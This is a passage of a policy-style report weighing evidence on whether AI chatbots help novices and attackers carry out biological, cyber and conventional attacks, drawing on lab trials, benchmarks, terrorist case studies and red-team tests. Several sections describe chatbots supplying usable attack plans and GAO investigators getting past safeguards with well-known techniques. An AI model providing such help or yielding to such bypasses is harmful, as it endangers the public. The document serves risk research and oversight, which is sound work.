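Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where it is unclear which safeguards are necessary, and applies the stricter safeguards to its strongest models by default. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the 63% figure describes a model from May 2025.

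Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a newer trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists, who scored 0.37 on average with the internet and 0.64 with AI, a gain of about 1.7-fold. Even their best plans were not fully workable. The gain is smaller than the 2.5-fold gain for Opus 4, but the tests were different and the specialists could correct more of the remaining mistakes themselves.

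### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the hands-on work, which critics of premise 4 consider the main barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do that work. The trial ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

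Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, attempting five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The models ran without their safety filters. The assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance so they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

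Success meant completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the outcome with a companion survey, in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both sets of figures were far too high. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from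 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17.5%.

Results on individual parts of the work were more favorable to AI. On one of the core tasks, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% against 63%), though this was one of many comparisons. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

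Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading, and a very large one is unlikely for these people, models and tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary from Active Site, which ran the trial, also says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect on the most demanding measure.

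The participants' opinions support this. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. On one task, where the models often gave wrong details, the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

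An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared an AI reasoning model with the internet alone. The participants were about ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience of this kind. The pilot found some signs of a benefit from AI, but none were statistically significant. With so few participants, it was more useful for working out how to run such a trial than for measuring the effect.

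### Up to 13 hours at a computer

The other large study of February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger difference. Its 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or did design work on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task, either with or without AI. People with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

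After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the description, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The gain is still large, though people using AI got most of the answers wrong.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. On one virology test, the averages were 5% for novices without AI, 22% for experts and 28% for novices with AI. However, the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The comparison shows that AI and extra time can make up for a lot of missing knowledge on questions like these, but not that the novices had become better biologists.

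In the one set of tasks where AI didn't help, everyone received the scientific paper most relevant to the problem, and people without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). This is probably because much of the AI's value usually lies in finding the right source, which everyone here already had. But this result is less reliable than the others because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

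AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI averaged 25%. Participants seem to have asked for the wrong kind of help or rejected good answers, since those who deferred more to the models did better. This makes it harder to define a proficient user. Good judgement helps someone catch a model's mistakes, but a person who knows less than the model can also overrule it when it is right.

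The study had weaknesses besides its size. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some had tested AI models before, so they weren't novices in every sense. A few found questions from two of the sets online. However, the benefit appeared on seven of the eight sets, so it is hard to attribute to one faulty test.

### Why the two results differ

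Both studies tested novices in biology with models from roughly the same period, but the laboratory study found little or no effect and the computer study found a large one. The upper end of the range for completing the core laboratory tasks is 2.62-fold, below the computer study's estimate of about 3.4-fold. The studies' uncertainty ranges overlap a little, so chance might explain part of the gap, but the more natural explanation is that they measured different things.

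In a task done at a computer, an AI can supply the finished answer, and the person only has to recognise and submit it. In a laboratory, the person also has to notice what is happening, describe it, choose from real equipment and carry out the advice. If most people fail at one of these other steps, an AI can greatly improve their understanding while only slightly increasing the work they complete.

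The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes non-experts who wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure. Their odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. The practical difference depends on the success rate without AI. At that ratio, a rate of 5% would rise to about 20%, and a rate of 50% would rise to about 82%. The institute tested some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory to check that its graders were judging feasibility sensibly.

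Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI and that those who used it more succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the one task where enough people succeeded to test it. Neither result is much evidence about cause, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, and struggling may also lead people to ask more.

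### Criticisms of the trials

All these experiments use substitutes for what an attacker would really do. Bengio and colleagues explain that testing whether an AI helps with actual weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Failure at such a task is more informative than success, since someone who can't do the harmless version in a good laboratory is unlikely to manage the dangerous version in a makeshift one. Even the successful participants in Hong and colleagues' experiment had not shown that they could run a whole project, because the researchers had provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

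Motivation is harder to imitate, since a student paid by the hour may give up where a would-be killer would not. Participants in the laboratory trial mostly persisted, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and received a bonus for completing the programme. Both groups had the same incentives, so low motivation doesn't automatically bias the comparison, but it could change the size of the uplift in either direction. A determined person might need AI less than an ordinary participant because they would find the answers elsewhere, or might gain more from it by questioning it until it solved a problem that made others stop.

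The trials are also short compared with the project in the thought experiment. The longest offered participants 156 hours of work and barred them from studying the tasks at home. More time could have favoured the AI group, whose members had usually got further when the trial ended. But it could also have let the group without AI catch up, since an assistant that mainly saves time matters less to someone with no deadline. A longer trial with repeated measurements could distinguish between these possibilities, but it would be expensive.

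The trials mostly tested novices, while the thought experiment assumes a proficient user, and this is perhaps the most important gap for the argument. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, which is enough to learn some good habits but hardly enough to learn to manage a long project. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs. A skilled project manager who knew little biology might therefore have gained more. The evidence for this is indirect. People who used the models more heavily did no better, and nobody appears to have run the trial with participants selected for managing projects well.

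*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the laboratory trial, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure for the most extreme risks. Specialists already know the techniques, so they need less help, can spot bad advice, and may reach a dangerous level of ability first. However, novices are far more numerous, and trained people may be less likely to want mass harm. Trials on one group still can't substitute for trials on the other. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 suggested improvements to a routine procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The experiments tested the quality of the model's ideas but didn't measure how much a specialist gained from them.

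Almost all the published evidence is about biology, although the argument for premise 4 is stronger for cyberattacks. The UK institute therefore commissioned a randomised trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on attackers below expert level because little was known about how the growing risk varied with skill. Digital tasks can copy real conditions more closely than harmless biology tasks can, but causing deaths would take much more than breaking into a practice network.

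The models used in a careful trial are out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and mostly used older models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The best models of November 2026 can finish far longer software tasks than GPT-5 could. Software is not laboratory biology, so the uplift can't simply be scaled up to match, but the estimate of 1.42-fold uplift for mid-2025 should not be treated as an upper limit for late 2026.

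METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, acknowledges that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles but argues for more of them. This is because even an outdated trial can show what a high score on a quick test means in practice, and researchers can run the quick test on every new model.

### What benchmark scores add

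A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to an AI, often with a human score for comparison. It is easy to repeat and measures what the model knows, but it usually involves no user. A METR researcher notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on practical troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory trial, however, participants with access to o3 completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. A novice may not know which question to ask, or may describe the problem so badly that a correct answer is useless.

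Scores have nevertheless risen enough to matter. By late 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 leading systems. The best scored almost 90% higher than experts on its troubleshooting questions, where the experts averaged 44% in biology. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, so users have less need to describe a problem in words. These tests draw on problems novices meet when following instructions, so they reflect the help an amateur would want better than a test of textbook facts does.

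Benchmarks become less useful for judging safety as models surpass human scores. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four parts of one biology benchmark that Anthropic used, and scored 48% on a virology test where experts averaged 22%. Benchmarks can show that a model lacks a necessary skill, but they can't show whether a person could finish a project with the help of a model that scores well. Harder questions wouldn't solve that problem, so companies also use human trials and long interviews with specialists.

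### How companies turn the evidence into thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before the evidence is complete, and Bengio and colleagues describe how three did so in 2025. OpenAI classifies a model as "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. It put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in this class as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Anthropic also applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

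These decisions mean that the available tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of uplift, not that a company measured one. This matters when people cite the classifications as evidence for premise 4, because a precautionary decision can be correct even if the danger later proves small.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The decision about CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models, and Anthropic thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. It gave a later model, Claude Opus 5, the same classification.

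In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 said that a model meets the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher CB-2 threshold if it could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons. Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that the model met only CB-1. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

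These statements don't contradict the modest effect in the laboratory trial, although they sound very different from it. They concern models about a year newer, and they describe what a model could do for someone who used it well, while the trial measured the average result for students who often used it badly. A company also has reasons to err towards caution, because underestimating the help could lead to many deaths. Its judgement is good evidence that models can now supply much of the knowledge such a project needs, but weaker evidence about how many people could turn that knowledge into a weapon. The laboratory trial tried to measure the latter, using harmless tasks and mid-2025 models.

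## What attackers and plotters have done with AI so far

The trials in the previous section used volunteers and harmless tasks. Evidence about people who intend harm comes from investigations of plots and from AI companies' records of their own users. Researchers who pose as attackers provide further evidence.

Plots involving AI show that people with violent intentions have used it, but they rarely show whether it made a difference, because nobody can rerun a plot without the AI. Companies can read what their users typed, including users who never got close to an attack. But they usually can't tell what a user intended or did next, and each company sees only the activity on its own service. Researchers posing as attackers know exactly what they asked for and can repeat the test on many models. But nobody carries out the resulting plans, so the tests measure what a chatbot will provide but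 not what a person could do with it.

### Plots in which someone used AI

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on 28 October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, collects cases of plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 and leaves out propaganda. It first gives the total as at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots, then as twelve violent ones. One figure may be a mistake, or one of the twelve plotters may have had no extremist motive. Either total works out to about one known plot every two months.

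Public details about these cases are often limited. In late August, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning but have not said how, so outsiders can't judge whether it made any difference.

In *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reports more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which an AI acted as an operational assistant. The organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths. It also connects ChatGPT with the explosion that killed people in New Delhi in November 2025. According to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the organisation found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used the chatbot for research before the explosion. A link between an AI and a death doesn't mean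 that the victim would have lived without the AI.

Neither count compares plots that involved AI with plots that didn't, which would be necessary to measure AI's effect. In a country where half the population uses chatbots, police will find chatbot conversations on many plotters' phones even if the conversations changed nothing. For example, using invented numbers, if 30 of 100 plotters who used AI carried out their attacks, and so did 30 of 100 who didn't use it, AI use would be very common but would have had no visible effect on success.

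Even a real difference between the two groups could be misleading. Police learn most about plots that fail, and a plot may fail because a chat history exposes it. Plotters who type their intentions into a commercial service may also be more careless than those who don't. Both effects would make AI look less useful in the public record than it is to a careful person.

### Las Vegas and British Columbia

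On 1 January 2025, a serving soldier in the US Army Special Forces shot himself in a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people. The police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations, and the local sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

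The AI probably saved the soldier some searching, but there is little sign that it changed the outcome. He had years of military training, and Breivik built a far more destructive bomb in 2011 without training or AI. The soldier described the explosion in his notes as a wake-up call, so he may not have been seeking mass harm.

In the other, much deadlier case, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two people at home and six at a school in February 2026, then committed suicide. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that authorities say gunmen in Canada and Florida used AI to plan mass shootings. OpenAI had banned the Canadian attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but not alerted the police.

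A school shooting doesn't require the expertise discussed in premise 4, so an AI probably didn't make this one possible. It is harder to rule out that the AI affected the attacker's resolve or timing.

The original thought experiment excludes this possibility because it assumes that the AI has no opinion about the user's aims and that the user never wavers. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's research, argues that a chatbot can help a would-be attacker without revealing anything decisive, by easing a hesitation, correcting a misunderstanding or making the person feel that somebody takes the project seriously. If so, an AI can increase the number of people who want to cause harm and persist, as well as the number who are able to. Neither of these two cases shows that this happened, and testing the idea would require the full conversations and some way of knowing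 what the attacker would otherwise have done.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Much better evidence of sustained use comes from an armed group, Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria in summer 2025 and early 2026. They came from both major factions, including Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The programme published the study, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), in July.

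HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the results. Both factions used AI before, during and after operations, and both had set up specialist units behind the front line. Members of these units questioned several commercial chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions up the ranks. Foreign jihadists had come to teach the use of AI, and around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

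The thought experiment assumes a proficient user, and Boko Haram seems to have deliberately trained some. These few people asked the questions and judged the answers, so the fighters who needed the advice didn't have to know how to get it. A person working alone has to both get the advice and use it, but can learn how to get it without attending a training camp.

Former members described deadlier weapons and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Measuring AI's contribution would be difficult even with full access to the camps, because it arrived with foreign visitors who also brought laptops, contacts and their own advice, and some of the improvement may be due to them.

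The 27 people interviewed after leaving an armed group may have misremembered, exaggerated or said what they thought a researcher wanted to hear, and nobody can check most of their stories. However, members of both rival factions described similar units and training. For the central finding to be false, most of them would have had to invent much the same organisation independently.

According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed the jump. The deaths illustrate the old argument about tacit knowledge, that instructions can't replace skill gained through practice. Someone working alone, unlike an organisation with plenty of fighters, can't continue after a fatal mistake.

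The accounts also describe older AI models. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although they dated some training sessions as late as 2025. Current models are far more capable and have different safeguards, so the study is a poor guide to what the same units could get from a chatbot today.

Some interviewees said Boko Haram had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties, but its use of AI remained conventional. The group killed dozens of people in single attacks long before it had chatbots, so it could already cause harm at the lower end of what this report counts as mass harm. The study is therefore evidence that AI can make an effective armed group somewhat more effective, but it is much weaker evidence about how AI would affect a lone person with no weapons or followers.

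The public record may understate jihadists' use of AI, because propaganda is the part that outsiders can see online. Before the study, the prevailing view was that jihadists had adopted AI slowly and used it mostly for propaganda. If two factions could build specialist units around commercial chatbots without this becoming widely known, other groups could be doing the same.

### What Anthropic found among its own users

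Companies can see some of this hidden use. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't show how common misuse is.

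The effect of AI is clearest in the cyber cases. Anthropic says a politically motivated hacker, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaching a software supplier and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In a Russian espionage operation, the human operator intervened mostly to refine the AI's workflows.

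In these real cases of premises 2 and 3, one person or a small team combined many information tasks into a large project. The cases fit the earlier finding that premise 4 comes closest to holding for cyberattacks. But the harm was theft, spying and extortion, and Anthropic doesn't describe any resulting deaths. Anthropic had no comparison group of hackers without AI, so it based its estimate of the uplift on the operations' speed, scale and depth.

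In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that skill at directing AI distinguished high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill did. This is the most direct evidence from real offenders for the assumption that a user's proficiency with AI matters. It is also consistent with the reports from Nigeria that Boko Haram trained people specifically to query AI systems.

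The finding calls for caution because the sample includes only people Anthropic caught. A highly skilled technician who used AI sparingly might never have attracted attention. If Anthropic also judged an actor's risk partly by how extensively they used AI, part of the relationship would follow from the definition. Directing an AI also accomplishes more in cyber work, where the AI can carry out the next step itself, than in a project that ends in physical work.

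The biological cases in the September report are harder to interpret because they involved trained scientists whose purpose Anthropic could not establish. The company may have interrupted ordinary science, or it may have stopped the kind of expert who could accomplish the most with an AI's help. The cases don't show that trained people are more likely than others to want mass harm, because specialists' precise questions attract more attention than beginners' vague ones.

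ABC News reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to develop missiles with Anthropic's model. They may have failed because the model's advice wasn't enough or because Anthropic intervened early.

Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says there were no cyber cases on these models at least partly because of their extra safeguards. That is plausible, but the public had access to a model of this class only towards the end of the period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The biological and weapons cases therefore show what people attempted with models weaker than the best now available.

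### Four chatbots, one attempt each

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, covers the four most-used services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators tested two, chosen at random, on planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two on planning an attack on infrastructure meant to cause economic harm.

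Each of the four services produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every test, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with well-known techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including, according to ABC News, a bomb squad commander. GAO concluded that all four services had supplied enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

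The investigators tested each service only once. All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if the true success rate were 50%, so the result doesn't show that such attempts nearly always work. The result also can't be used to rank the companies, and GAO did not disclose which service gave which answers. But an attacker who fails can try again, so a 50% success rate would be almost as useful to them as 100%.

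Experts judged the conventional attack plans in GAO's study "viable", whereas every plan in Anthropic's 2025 trial of biological weapons planning had critical failures. The results are compatible because people have written workable plans for conventional attacks without AI for over a century, while even specialists find biological weapons planning difficult.

GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but its investigators were impressed that chatbots combined it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. Beginners would probably gain most from the time saved in finding, choosing and combining information. However, GAO had no second team doing the same job with only a search engine, so the weeks or months are an estimate, and nobody can calculate from the test how much the chatbots helped.

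The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. Their response is a reason to doubt that the same tests would succeed today, but it doesn't refute the finding that well-known techniques worked in April. GAO's test also couldn't show whether a company would have noticed a real customer who kept returning for months.

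### A third of the answers

Tech Against Terrorism used a much larger sample in its pilot benchmark, which tested 27 models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the organization's staff graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model. These were spread over 26 kinds of misuse, so each model gave only three or four answers on each kind. Each test was a single question and answer in English, with no second attempt.

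The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the material. Around a third of all answers gave what the organisation considered usable help beyond an ordinary search. The German broadcaster DW reported the share as 32% and the total as more than 2,300 requests. At 32%, about three-quarters of the answers that were not full refusals contained something usable.

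The average depends on the choice of models. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight and four were closed models that people access through their developer. The researchers included two models without working safety training as a worst case, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, and all of that compliance counted as usable help, leaving those two out would lower the average from 32% to about 27%. That is still a lot, but someone who opens a popular chatbot doesn't necessarily have a 27% chance of getting such help. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

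Tech Against Terrorism examined the objection about search engines more carefully than most testers do. It used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the difference. On the most dangerous classes of weapon, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. One such answer is a low threshold, and the comparison depends on the quality of the searches, but it addresses a question that GAO left open.

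The comparison shows that some models provided more than anyone could find quickly. It doesn't show that a beginner could use the extra help, because nobody in the test tried to. The thought experiment's patient user also has time to visit a good library, which may hold the same information. The figure of a third may therefore overstate the value of one answer. It may also understate the value of a long conversation, because a test with a single question can't measure months of help with troubleshooting.

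By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. This standard is strict, since a model that gave such an answer to one mass-casualty question in 200, at random, would have a 63% chance of failing a test with 200 of them. But it makes sense if an attacker can also ask 200 questions and needs only one answer.

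In another test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected over 700 responses from ten popular chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped to plan violent attacks. Teenagers matter here because around a third of the people arrested in the European Union on suspicion of terrorist links in 2025 were under 18 (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). Few teenagers have the expertise or money for a difficult project, but many have time, and they can ask a chatbot things they would never ask an adult.

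### Has conventional violence become deadlier?

People who plan conventional violence use AI, and commercial services have often helped them. Whether more people have died as a result is much less certain. Former Boko Haram members provide the best evidence of a practical gain, but even they can't separate the effect of AI from that of human trainers.

Figures for Europe show no obvious surge in terrorism. Cook reports 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled. Six people died, and none of the attacks caused mass casualties. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed.

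A dramatic change would show up in these figures, but a modest one could easily be missed. A yearly count of 45 attacks can vary by about 13 in either direction by chance alone, so a 20% increase due to AI could pass unnoticed. The number of deaths depends even more on chance, since one successful bombing could multiply it. Most of the official reports also date from 2025, before the latest models were released.

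Sceptics expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Broekaret and Clarke describe the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and available off the shelf. A chatbot is all three, which explains why plotters use it. But the theory also suggests that most will use it to prepare the simple attacks they already favour.

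The known cases so far mostly fit that expectation, but the evidence is biased in two ways. The record probably understates how common AI use is among violent people, because police may never search a phone or learn of a failed plotter, and no company may have a record if the model ran on someone's own computer. News coverage probably overstates AI's average effect, because reporters will mention a chatbot in the headline even if the attacker asked it very little, and will leave out ordinary sources such as a bus timetable.

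### Mass harm and the short record

Undetected use matters less for the largest attacks, since nobody could hide one that killed thousands. No attack of that size is known to have involved an AI assistant since ChatGPT appeared four years ago. But such attacks would be rare anyway, and four years is a short time. Four years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 53%, by the same calculation that gave 8% for the 35 years of unconventional attacks.

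The relevant record is shorter than it looks, because the AI systems of 2023 were much weaker than those of late 2026. The models that Anthropic treats as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, have been available for only part of that period. Because the record mostly involves older models, it provides little evidence about how dangerous these newer ones are.

Unsuccessful attempts would be more informative, but they are easier to miss. A person who works at home for six months and gives up may leave no trace except in a company's logs, and Anthropic's biological cases show how ambiguous those logs can be. The public record so far contains no case in which an untrained person used AI to get much further with such a weapon than untrained people got before. One well-documented case of this kind would be stronger evidence for premise 4 than any number of examples of chatbots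 answering forbidden questions.

Its absence is mildly reassuring about the models of 2024 and 2025. It is too early to tell for newer models, because arrests and trials reveal what people were doing months or years earlier. Someone who began a year-long project when Fable 5 came out this summer would still be working on it.

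## How wider access changes the expected harm

The argument about obedient AI assistants concludes that access to capability largely sets the risk. The record of real plots is too short to test this, so the next best thing is to split the risk into parts and see how much each one matters. A simple way to do that is

A = N × q × s

Here A is the expected number of successful attacks in a year. N is the number of people with access to an AI of a given ability, q is the share of them who would attempt an attack that year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which one could estimate with the chain of stages described earlier. The expected harm is A times H, the average harm from a successful attack.

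Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use an AI assistant, one in 50 million of them attempts a mass-casualty attack each year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That makes two attempts a year and, on average, one success every 500 years. If a stronger AI raised each attempt's chance of success to 1%, there would be one success every 50 years on average, and the chance of at least one successful attack in a decade would rise from 2% to 18%.

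If the developer gives the stronger AI to only 100,000 vetted people, the figure falls back to about 0.002. The vetted people account for 0.00002 of that. Nearly all of the total comes from the other 99.9 million users, who still have the older AI.

Vetted people probably have more training than average users, so their attempts might succeed 10% of the time instead of 1%, but that would still add only 0.0002 attacks a year. The risk would be greater if the programme attracted people intending harm. If one vetted person in 50,000 made an attempt each year, this small group would produce 0.02 successful attacks a year, as many as if everybody had the stronger AI. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, they came from someone who had passed his employer's checks.

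The formula also treats q and s as separate, but a better chance of success may persuade more people to try. If the stronger AI also tripled the number of attempts, general release would lead to 0.06 attacks a year. Some of these attacks would happen without any AI. If the same people would succeed 0.05% of the time using only the internet, the older AI accounts for half of the original 0.002 attacks a year.

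### How many people would try

The share of people who would try is the least known number in the formula. Binder's database of unconventional plots gives a rough lower bound. Individuals and small cells account for 22% of its 593 events since 1990, or about 3.7 events a year. The world population averaged nearly seven billion over that period, so this is roughly one event a year for every two billion people. The true share must be higher, because the database misses people who gave up in private and some who never began because they thought such an attack was beyond them.

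Bostrom gives a much higher figure in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction if doing so became very easy, whatever the punishment. The table applies both figures, and the invented one between them, to the same 100 million users. The top row makes the extreme assumption that everyone who is willing tries every year.

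| Share who try each year | Attempts a year | Successes if all have the older AI | Successes if all have the stronger AI | Successes if only 100,000 vetted people have the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 50 million | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 2 billion | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The expected number of attacks differs by a factor of 2,000 between the top and bottom rows, and no one can say with confidence which row is closest to the truth. But in every row, general release is ten times as dangerous as restricted release. Restricted release is therefore safer whatever the value of q, though how much safer, and so how much inconvenience it can justify, depends on q.

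### Easy nukes

Bostrom's figure of one in a million comes from a thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require material that is very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a few everyday objects had been enough, so that any inventive science student could have worked out how to destroy a city.

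Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make and Szilard persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics. The ban makes people wonder what the government is hiding, and some of the excluded physicists guess the secret. Others leak it or rediscover it abroad. Confiscating the ingredients fails because they are everywhere. Attackers start destroying cities, and governments resort to constant surveillance and brutal punishments. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. He argues that civilisation was lucky, because nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

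Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing or global governance. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

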